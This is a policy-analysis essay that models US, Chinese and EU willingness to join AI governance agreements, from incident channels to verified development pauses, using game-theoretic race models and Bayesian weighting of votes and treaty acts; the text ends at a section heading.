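# Modelling buy-in from the United States, China and the European Union in international AI governance agreements

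## What buy-in means and which agreements are in question

International AI governance consists of the treaties, standards, institutions and informal understandings that states use to try to manage the effects of artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant fields. There is no higher authority over the states that host the developers of these systems, so an agreement works only if those states want it to. Buy-in is a party's willingness to join an agreement, bring it into force at home, comply with it and stay in it.

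The United States and China matter because their companies build nearly all of the leading models. The European Union (EU) matters because it has a large market, a supplier that chipmakers depend on, and a binding law on general-purpose models, the AI Act of 2024.

### Four stages of buy-in

Governments can agree on something without signing anything. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. A signed agreement would give others a public text to hold the two governments to, though many treaties bind a state only once it has ratified them.

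Putting an agreement into force at home involves legislators, agencies and companies. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that make AI companies report incidents, and would then have to settle on a threshold for alerting the other side. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires such reports, and that bills to require them have stalled in Congress. The Chinese government has ample authority over its technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight and no specialised body leads it.

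Compliance is also separate from ratification, because a state can ratify an agreement and still cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier development between two rival countries. Both gain from the pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret.

Whether a country stays in an agreement depends on conditions that nobody knows when it is signed. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht recalls that the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme did not last, even though the United States, China and Russia supported it and Iran mostly complied. The United States has also withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization, and in 2026 the London policy institute Chatham House listed these withdrawals among the reasons international institutions have weakened.

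Each stage needs its own model, because different people decide at each and they weigh different things. A leader deciding whether to sign weighs diplomatic credit against criticism at home. Legislators voting on a reporting law hear from the companies that would bear its cost. A government considering cheating compares the gain from a secret advance with the chance of detection, and one considering leaving looks at whether the agreement still suits it now that circumstances have changed. A count of signatures and announcements alone would record the incident channel as a success in both capitals, without showing whether anyone will ever send a report through it.

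### Four kinds of agreement

Willingness is also specific to an agreement. The agreements under discussion range from setting up a telephone line to admitting foreign inspectors to data centres, and a party may accept the first and refuse the second.

Incident notification requires the least of states. One state tells another about something that has already gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers. The real example is the US-China channel, which is still new. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The plan for an incident line came from US officials before the summit.

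Exchanging safety information goes further, since it covers systems that have not failed. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A country gives up fairly little by sharing test methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) contains a more demanding proposal, under which rivals would tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do. This information would help a rival judge how far behind it is and what to target in a conflict.

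Common standards or certification give outsiders a say in what a country's companies may build. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, including a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions. Most such proposals apply above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so two governments that both favour certification could mean very different things by it. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could order a pause, which comes close to a limit on development.

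Limits on AI development that are verified by inspection require the most from the parties. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan takes as a test case, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on verification strong enough for parties that do not trust each other, and it acknowledges that such an agreement faces significant political obstacles today.

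The least demanding agreements may also come first. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected non-binding steps to precede treaties, which are slow to negotiate and ratify. It is much less certain that the later steps will follow. Trump agreed to the incident channel but has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Beijing has joined the safety talks while objecting to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can accommodate. These positions are consistent, since the agreements both governments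 have accepted so far do not restrict the race for capability.

### What the three parties hold

A party's assets determine what it would give up and what it could withhold from others. The United States has the leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It also cites Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, which estimated a gap of six to seven months between two slightly earlier models.

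The EU has developers too, including the French company Mistral, but none at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, as California's law on frontier AI does. According to published estimates, Mistral was below that threshold on 30 July 2026. The paper therefore classes the EU as a middle power, meaning a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity lets it affect how models are deployed and what their developers must show. A slightly wider definition fits the EU better, because it also has a supplier that chipmakers depend on. Under that definition, a middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, suppliers or institutions that developers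 need.

Estimated shares of computing capacity depend on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by buyer and excludes smuggled ones, while Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* compares the performance of large clusters. Figures for the EU are rougher. One comes from a chart in a bank newsletter, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Another, from the *Compute Forecast* of the scenario project Europe 2031, is an assumed share for Europe as a whole.

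| Measure of AI computing capacity | United States | China | EU | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | no figure | 27 October 2026 |
| Chips by owner (Epoch AI) | no figure | just over 5% | no figure | end of 2025 |
| Performance of clusters (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | no figure | May 2025 |
| Frontier compute (MUFG) | about 75% | 15% | under 5% | February 2026 |
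| Scenario assumption (Europe 2031) | no figure | no figure | about 5% (all Europe) | undated |

MUFG's figures for the United States and China match Epoch's of May 2025, so the chart may well rest on data older than its date. China's share is the hardest to measure because its laboratories also use chips rented abroad or smuggled in. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts remote access at roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and a US rule of 16 November now restricts it. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 amounts to about a third of China's total. Estimating how China would fare in a race requires counting the capacity its laboratories can use anywhere in the world, while planning inspections requires counting the capacity on Chinese soil.

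The United States has a strong position in chip supply but is not self-sufficient. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. Washington also controls which chips China may buy. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip available to China under licence was the second-tier H200, and Chinese buyers had ordered few, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The EU's strongest asset is further up the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and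 ships none of them to China, according to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an opinion column by the investor Shayne Heffernan.

Market size makes the three parties somewhat more equal. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, the United States 340 million and China 1.4 billion. But population is a poor guide to AI spending. Epoch reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

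### Payoffs, outside options and stable outcomes

The terms used to model these decisions come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the value that a party puts on an outcome, counting everything it cares about, from income to security. The outside option is what a party expects to get if it does not join. The joining condition is that a party expects at least as much from joining as from its outside option. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when no party could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

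A state's outside option depends on how the others respond if it refuses to join. If the agreement would collapse without it, its outside option is the race. If the others would go ahead anyway, the state could benefit from the lower danger without restraining itself, so it is harder to persuade to join.

Two small games show why the ranking of outcomes matters so much. States A and B each choose to restrain AI development or to race. The numbers are illustrative ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's first. In a prisoner's dilemma each state likes best to race while the other holds back:

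| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same holds for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from joint restraint. If refusing to join means a race, the joining condition is met because 3 exceeds 2, so both states would sign and then cheat.

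A trust dilemma differs in one respect. Each state now ranks joint restraint above winning a race against a rival that holds back, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it builds:

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are now two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a joint race. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If we treat the ranks as amounts, A should restrain itself when it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same.

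In a trust dilemma, better information about the rival's intentions may be enough to secure cooperation, and even an incident channel or an exchange of test results could help a little. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither measure would change which choice is better for each side, so an agreement has to change the payoffs through inspection and penalties, or through side payments, which are benefits given in return for joining. Gan's model has features of both games. Without monitoring, each side is tempted to advance secretly. With enough monitoring to deter this, joint restraint can hold, though mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. Which game the United States and China are in depends on how much each fears an uncontrolled system compared with losing the race, which a threshold model can quantify.

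### The sceptical case, and what a model can do about it

Many analysts doubt that the demanding kinds of agreement are possible. Chatham House finds enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both Washington and Beijing at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through domestic law, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. On this view, substantive governance may come only after a crisis, when inaction has become worse than coordination.

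Leicht argues that governments lack incentives to reach an agreement, and that researchers have mistaken this for a lack of good designs. Washington mostly wants things from other countries that have little to do with AI, such as manufacturing or military bases. A Chinese initiative would fail without equally strong American backing, and middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to drive one. He also objects, in a point that bears directly on modelling, that governments keep revising their view of how important AI is, so a bargain that suits everyone's interests today may suit nobody's by the time a treaty is ready. He would rather prepare narrow measures for use in a crisis, and cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible once Britain could no longer afford the naval race.

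Both analyses predate the September summit, but the summit does little to refute them, because an incident channel is not an enforceable limit. The sceptics are probably right about limits subject to inspection under the conditions of 2026, and a model that confidently predicted buy-in to such an agreement would be suspect.

Still, both arguments are claims about the joining condition, and a model can show which part of it would have to change. Chatham House describes the United States as having a good outside option, which a serious accident or a smaller lead over China would make worse. For China the obstacle is the cost of being inspected, and here Leicht separates design from incentives too sharply, because an inspection method that kept model weights confidential would change China's incentive. Gan's example illustrates how much such a change could matter. With its assumed inputs, two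 rivals can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the pause out from the start. These inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates for the two countries, so the durations are not forecasts. Leicht's point about shifting beliefs also stands, but modellers can respond by running a model over a range of payoffs and rerunning it when a government changes its mind.

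## Writing down when a state prefers an agreement to a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) expresses the choice between pausing and racing as formulas for two states that could each build superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the mathematics is easy to check, and it shows how much each state would have to fear an uncontrolled system to keep to a pause.

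### A contest between a frontrunner and a laggard

The frontrunner is the state that is ahead in AI capability and the laggard is the state that is behind. Each chooses once between pausing and racing. Five quantities determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 when the two states are level. It has no natural unit, so nobody can convert a lead of six months into a value of Δ.
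- Uncertainty (σ) sets how much luck there is in the contest. When σ is close to 0, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.
- The safety level (s) is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe.
- The winner's advantage (W) is how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it safely, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all).
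- The cost of lost control (C) is the harm a state expects from an uncontrolled system, measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. At C = 3 the harm is three times as large as the prize.

Roussel and colleagues derive the 15% from surveys of AI researchers and warn that such surveys are very uncertain. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula always produces a winner, so it does not cover the case in which nobody succeeds.

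In this model, a "pause" makes development safe but does not end the contest. If both states pause, one still builds superintelligence first, with full precautions. A treaty that stopped development altogether would have different payoffs, because neither state could win while it was in force.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard wins with probability 1 − P. A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed by skipping precautions. Roussel and colleagues call this gain the boost:

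B = (1 − s) / σ

Racing alone has the same effect on the odds as adding 1 − s, or 0.15, to the racer's capability. If both race, the boosts cancel out.

A state's expected utility is its average payoff, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Let p be its chance of winning, s₁ its own safety level and s₂ its rival's:

EU = p × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (1 − p) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. An uncontrolled system does harm C to each state, whichever one built it.

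### Deriving the thresholds

The cooperation threshold is the value of C above which a state prefers to pause, given that its rival also pauses. To find the frontrunner's, suppose the laggard pauses. If the frontrunner pauses too, nothing can go wrong, and it expects

P + (1 − P)(1 − W)

If it races instead, its chance of winning rises from P to a higher value, Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ − B)), and it expects

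Q[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − Q)(1 − W)

Pausing is at least as good as racing when

PW ≥ Q[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]

The term (1 − s)(1 + C) is what racing puts at risk. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing the prize, worth 1, and suffering the harm C as well. Dividing by Q and rearranging gives

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − P/Q) − 1

Since 1 − P/Q equals (1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)), this is the frontrunner's cooperation threshold in the table below. The same method gives the unilateral threshold, which is the value of C above which a state prefers to pause even though its rival races. The laggard's formulas are the frontrunner's with P in place of 1 − P.

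The numerical columns use illustrative inputs (W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1), not estimates for the United States and China. The base case has a small gap, Δ = 0.05.

| Threshold for C | Formula | Δ = 0.05 | Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, cooperation | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | 0.96 | −0.38 |
| Laggard, cooperation | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 2.22 | 3.56 |
| Frontrunner, unilateral | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 6.45 | 1.35 |
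| Laggard, unilateral | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 11.28 | 16.38 |

The four thresholds in the original are correct as printed, but line 5 of its appendix has a slip. If Z is the frontrunner's chance of winning when it alone pauses, the line should read Z(1 − s)C ≥ sW(P − Z) − Z(1 − s).

### The base case

With a gap of 0.05, the frontrunner has a 62% chance of winning if both states pause or both race. Racing alone would raise that to 88%. The laggard can raise its chance from 38% to 73% by racing alone, so it has more to gain from breaking a pause.

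At C = 0.5, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption. It is also a prisoner's dilemma, because moving from a joint race to a joint pause would raise the frontrunner's payoff from 0.45 to 0.62 and the laggard's from 0.25 to 0.38.

At C = 1.5 the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but it is not worried enough to pause alone. The laggard would still race, so the result is again a joint race. Only the laggard's preference now prevents an agreement, so a side payment could change the outcome only if it went to the laggard.

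At C = 3 both states are above their cooperation thresholds and below their unilateral thresholds. The payoffs, with the frontrunner's first, are:

| C = 3, Δ = 0.05 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.62, 0.38 | −0.06, 0.29 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.35, −0.28 | 0.08, −0.13 |

A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so this is a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, the frontrunner should pause if it thinks the laggard is at least 34% likely to pause. The laggard needs to think the frontrunner is about 63% likely to pause. If the United States is the frontrunner and China the laggard, China would need more assurance that American laboratories would pause than the United States would need about Chinese ones.

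Once C exceeds 6.45, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause too, so a joint pause is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues call this Safe Harmony.

In this model, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race at any value of C, because racing together adds danger without changing the odds. The joining condition is therefore always met if refusing to sign means a race. The cooperation thresholds are harder to meet because they test whether a state would keep pausing while its rival does. The same thresholds apply to a state that expects the others to go ahead with the agreement even if it refuses to sign.

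### What changes when the gap, the risk or the odds change

Widening the gap to 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. At C = 2 it pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add risk. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% in a joint race, but there is no agreement and the frontrunner's caution lowers its own chance of winning.

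A wider gap makes a joint pause harder to sustain. When the two states are level, each has a cooperation threshold of 1.59, the minimum level of fear at which it would keep to a pause. The laggard's threshold rises to 2.22 at a gap of 0.05 and 3.56 at 0.2, because a state that is far behind gives up very little by gambling. Roussel and colleagues associate mutual racing with near parity. That is correct when near parity is compared with a very large gap, where the frontrunner pauses by itself, but a joint pause requires the least fear at exact parity. If the model is right, policies that widen the American lead, such as chip export controls, also raise China's threshold.

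The outcome also depends on how dangerous racing seems. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the laggard's cooperation threshold in the base case would be 3.90, and C = 3 would lead to a joint race. Two governments could agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about how likely racing is to cause one. More luck in the contest lowers the thresholds. With σ at 0.2 and the risk back at 15%, all four fall below 3, and a joint pause becomes the only stable outcome at C = 3.

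### Why race models reach different answers

Most of this work builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as having any number of competitors, who each make one choice. Depending on the version, they know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. A parameter called enmity compares the value of a disaster with the value of a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues changed the model by allowing a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat and by replacing a sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. They attribute the Trust and Subversion cases to these changes.

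Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, which agrees with the effect of a low σ. They also find that revealing capabilities can lower or raise risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while close rivals have more reason to compete hard. In the base case above, however, closeness makes a joint pause easier. The results probably differ because Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of racing at 15%, so a state in a close race cannot respond by cutting safety further. An agreement to exchange information about unreleased models could therefore make a race less intense or more so, depending on what the information shows.

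The models also differ on how weak laggards behave. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader, whereas a weak laggard in the Subversion case races. A state in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait and learn to reduce the risk, but a laggard that chooses only once cannot.

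Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that the race is a trust dilemma. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. They add that the system would be strong enough to defeat the state that built it if the state could not control it. Even if the state could control it, the system would give a few people enormous power at home.

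In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least one-in-nine likely to do the same, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect. That threshold is much lower than the 34% and 63% in the base case at C = 3. Katzke and Futerman include war and domestic upheaval among the harms of racing and treat the two states as alike, while Roussel and colleagues count only loss of control and allow one state to be ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trust dilemma occurs only when C is high enough for both states to pause together but too low for either to pause alone.

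Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States estimates a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it goes ahead. If an agreement brought the expected chance of Chinese development below 10%, restraint would be rational by the same reasoning.

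RAND, an American research organisation, has published two further studies. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. The model includes the returns that states earn on their investment before the race ends, and beliefs about costs and timelines. These returns matter because a real pause would immediately reduce states' income, a loss that the model of Roussel and colleagues leaves out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate as development continues, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

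### Would a likely winner join?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse a treaty that relies on a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor would let a country prove what the chip had been used for. Most of their analysis concerns whether a member would defect after joining, but they apply the same condition to entry. The treaty is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race safely is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If D is the risk of catastrophe in a race and w is a state's chance of winning, the state prefers the treaty when

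U × (1 − D) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie think it is reasonable to assume that U is at most 1.5 and D is at least 10%. With U at 1.5 and D at 10%, a state joins the agreement if its chance of winning the race is below 74%.

They also write that a state with an 80% chance of winning may still join, given plausible values. In their central example, where U = 1.5 and D = 10%, it would not, because racing is worth 1.08 and the treaty is worth 1. It would join if it had somewhat more fear (D above about 17%) or the prize were somewhat smaller (U below about 1.39), so the claim is possible. The gap is small enough that a modest concession from the laggard could close it. If U is 2 and D stays at 10%, the chance of winning above which a state refuses falls to 56%, and even a slight favourite might refuse. Their condition for a state to prefer the treaty whatever its chance of winning also needs correcting.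 It should be that D exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5, but the text has 1/U, which would be two thirds.

The leader is the reluctant party in Aarne and Petrie's analysis, whereas the laggard is in the base case of Roussel and colleagues, because the two agreements affect the lead differently. Aarne and Petrie assume a treaty that preserves the current balance of power and is worth the same to both sides, so the likely winner gives up the most by signing. Roussel and colleagues assume a pause in which safe development continues, so the frontrunner keeps its advantage and the laggard loses its best way of catching up. Which government is harder to persuade therefore depends partly on the text of the agreement. Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, as the laggard's formula would predict.

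| Model | Assumption that matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause leaves the contest running | The laggard is harder to persuade |
| Aarne and Petrie | A treaty is worth the same to both sides | The likely winner is harder to persuade |
| Katzke and Futerman | Racing also brings war and domestic upheaval | Both prefer restraint if they trust each other |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States trade safety for performance | Information can raise or lower the risk |
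| Stafford and colleagues | States can wait and learn | A weak laggard holds back |

### The dispute over decisive advantage

The base case sets W at 1, so the loser of the race gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the assumption behind this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing expect its first owner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might give its owner this advantage over a rival with today's systems, but they doubt it would do so over a rival only slightly behind. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

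A large lead would also be hard to keep. AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their models, and a rival that feared defeat could sabotage or bomb data centres. The main counterargument is that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make it more likely that no state stays in control. They do not present these arguments as conclusive.

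Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, joint restraint gives each state 3 and joint racing gives each 2. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for joint racing to 1, but a lone racer still does best. Racing stops being the better choice against a restrained rival only when doubts about decisive advantage lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, and even then the two choices are equal. The self-interested case for restraint is therefore weak on these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

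In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering W reduces every threshold. At C = 1.5 the base case produces a joint race, but a joint pause is also stable if W is below about 0.78. However, W and C may fall together. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a system able to defeat the world's armies would also do the most harm if it escaped. Someone who thinks AI will be less powerful than this should therefore lower both values, which may leave the case for a pause no stronger than before.

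Leaders' beliefs about W matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. The paper adds that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. It also quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he puts W close to 1. Convincing governments that a lead would be temporary could therefore help an agreement as much as convincing them that AI is dangerous.

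### More players, more moves and different beliefs

Roussel and colleagues include only two players because computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries. They expect more players to make a pause harder. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race among development teams, explains that a larger group is more likely to have at least one member that ignores safety and wins. For illustration, if each state had an independent 10% chance of racing, the chance that at least one raced would be 19% with two states and 41% with five. Adding the EU raises a different problem, because it would join a three-party agreement without being a contender in the race.

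Assuming a single move is less realistic, because states can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate to represent progress in safety research and institutions. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

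Of the two patterns, only racing can be an equilibrium when the danger is low, both racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can catch up) can be when it is intermediate, and only pacing can be when it is high. This closely resembles the progression from Preemption through Trust to Safe Harmony, so the main pattern does not depend on the single move. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing, but a racing equilibrium remains possible even when safety improves almost as fast as capabilities can.

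The two models differ on whether it is dangerous for a laggard to race to catch up. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races while the leader waits until either safety or the follower catches up. The follower adds no danger while it remains behind, since the risk depends only on the most advanced system. In Subversion, the laggard can win outright with an unsafe system, so its racing is dangerous. An agreement could reasonably let a laggard catch up to a level that the leader has already made safe, provided that inspectors could tell if it went further. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

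Experimental evidence suggests that people in a race react to more than the size of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in their unsafe choices. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind.

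These patterns fit the laggard's higher threshold and cast some doubt on the expectation that greater perceived danger alone will produce restraint. But the evidence is limited. The findings about opponents and race position come from exploratory analysis, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. The players were also individuals who bore the risk privately, whereas an uncontrolled system would harm both states.

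Finally, Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. Real governments may disagree about its value, and in the base case the outcome depends on which of them is more worried. If the frontrunner puts C at 3 and the laggard puts it at 1.5, both race. If the values are swapped, both exceed their cooperation thresholds and a joint pause can hold. An agreement can therefore hold when the frontrunner is fairly unworried, but not when the laggard is. Each state must also guess the other's value, so a laggard worried enough to pause may still race because it doubts that the frontrunner is worried enough too.

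Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of lost control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that concern has grown since 2023, but it does not give a value for C in Washington or Beijing. A government can fund a safety institute and still believe that losing the race would be worse than losing control.

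## Reading willingness from votes, signatures and official statements

Analysts have to estimate how much governments fear losing control of AI, or losing the race to build it, from what governments do, because governments do not publish this. Treaties, votes, summit texts and speeches are the easiest evidence to observe. Most of them concern agreements that require little, so analysts need rules for how much weight to give each one.

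### Coding the record

A coding table has one row for each kind of agreement and one column for each party. Each cell lists the party's most significant actions on that kind of agreement, with dates. It helps to note which government was in office, whether the action obliged the party to change anything and, if the party refused, what reason it gave.

From strongest to weakest, the acts are:

- ratifying a treaty, or passing a law to carry it out
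- signing a treaty without ratifying it
- signing a non-binding text or casting a recorded vote
- publishing one's own account of an agreement with another government
- making a speech or giving an interview

Ratification is the strongest evidence of willingness because it creates legal duties and often requires the consent of people outside the government. A speech is the weakest, since the speaker can say something different the next day.

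Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the weights differ so much:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the party is willing ÷ chance of the act if it is unwilling)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a government would accept both limits on AI development and inspections. The government then does one of three things. All the percentages are illustrative.

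| Act | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a vague summit text | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 32% |
| Refuses to sign the vague text | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 13% |
| Ratifies a treaty with binding audits | 60% | 5% | 12 | 84% |

An unwilling government signs a vague text almost as readily as a willing one, so a signature raises the estimate of willingness by only two points. A refusal lowers it much more, provided that the government objects to the text's content. Ten speeches with the same message are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because the same officials prepared them for the same purpose.

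Evidence about one kind of agreement also reveals little about another. A government that isn't worried enough about losing control to keep to a joint pause might still want a hotline, because a hotline slows nobody down and could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Agreeing to a hotline therefore does not show which side of its cooperation threshold a government is on.

### Three cases that a simple count gets wrong

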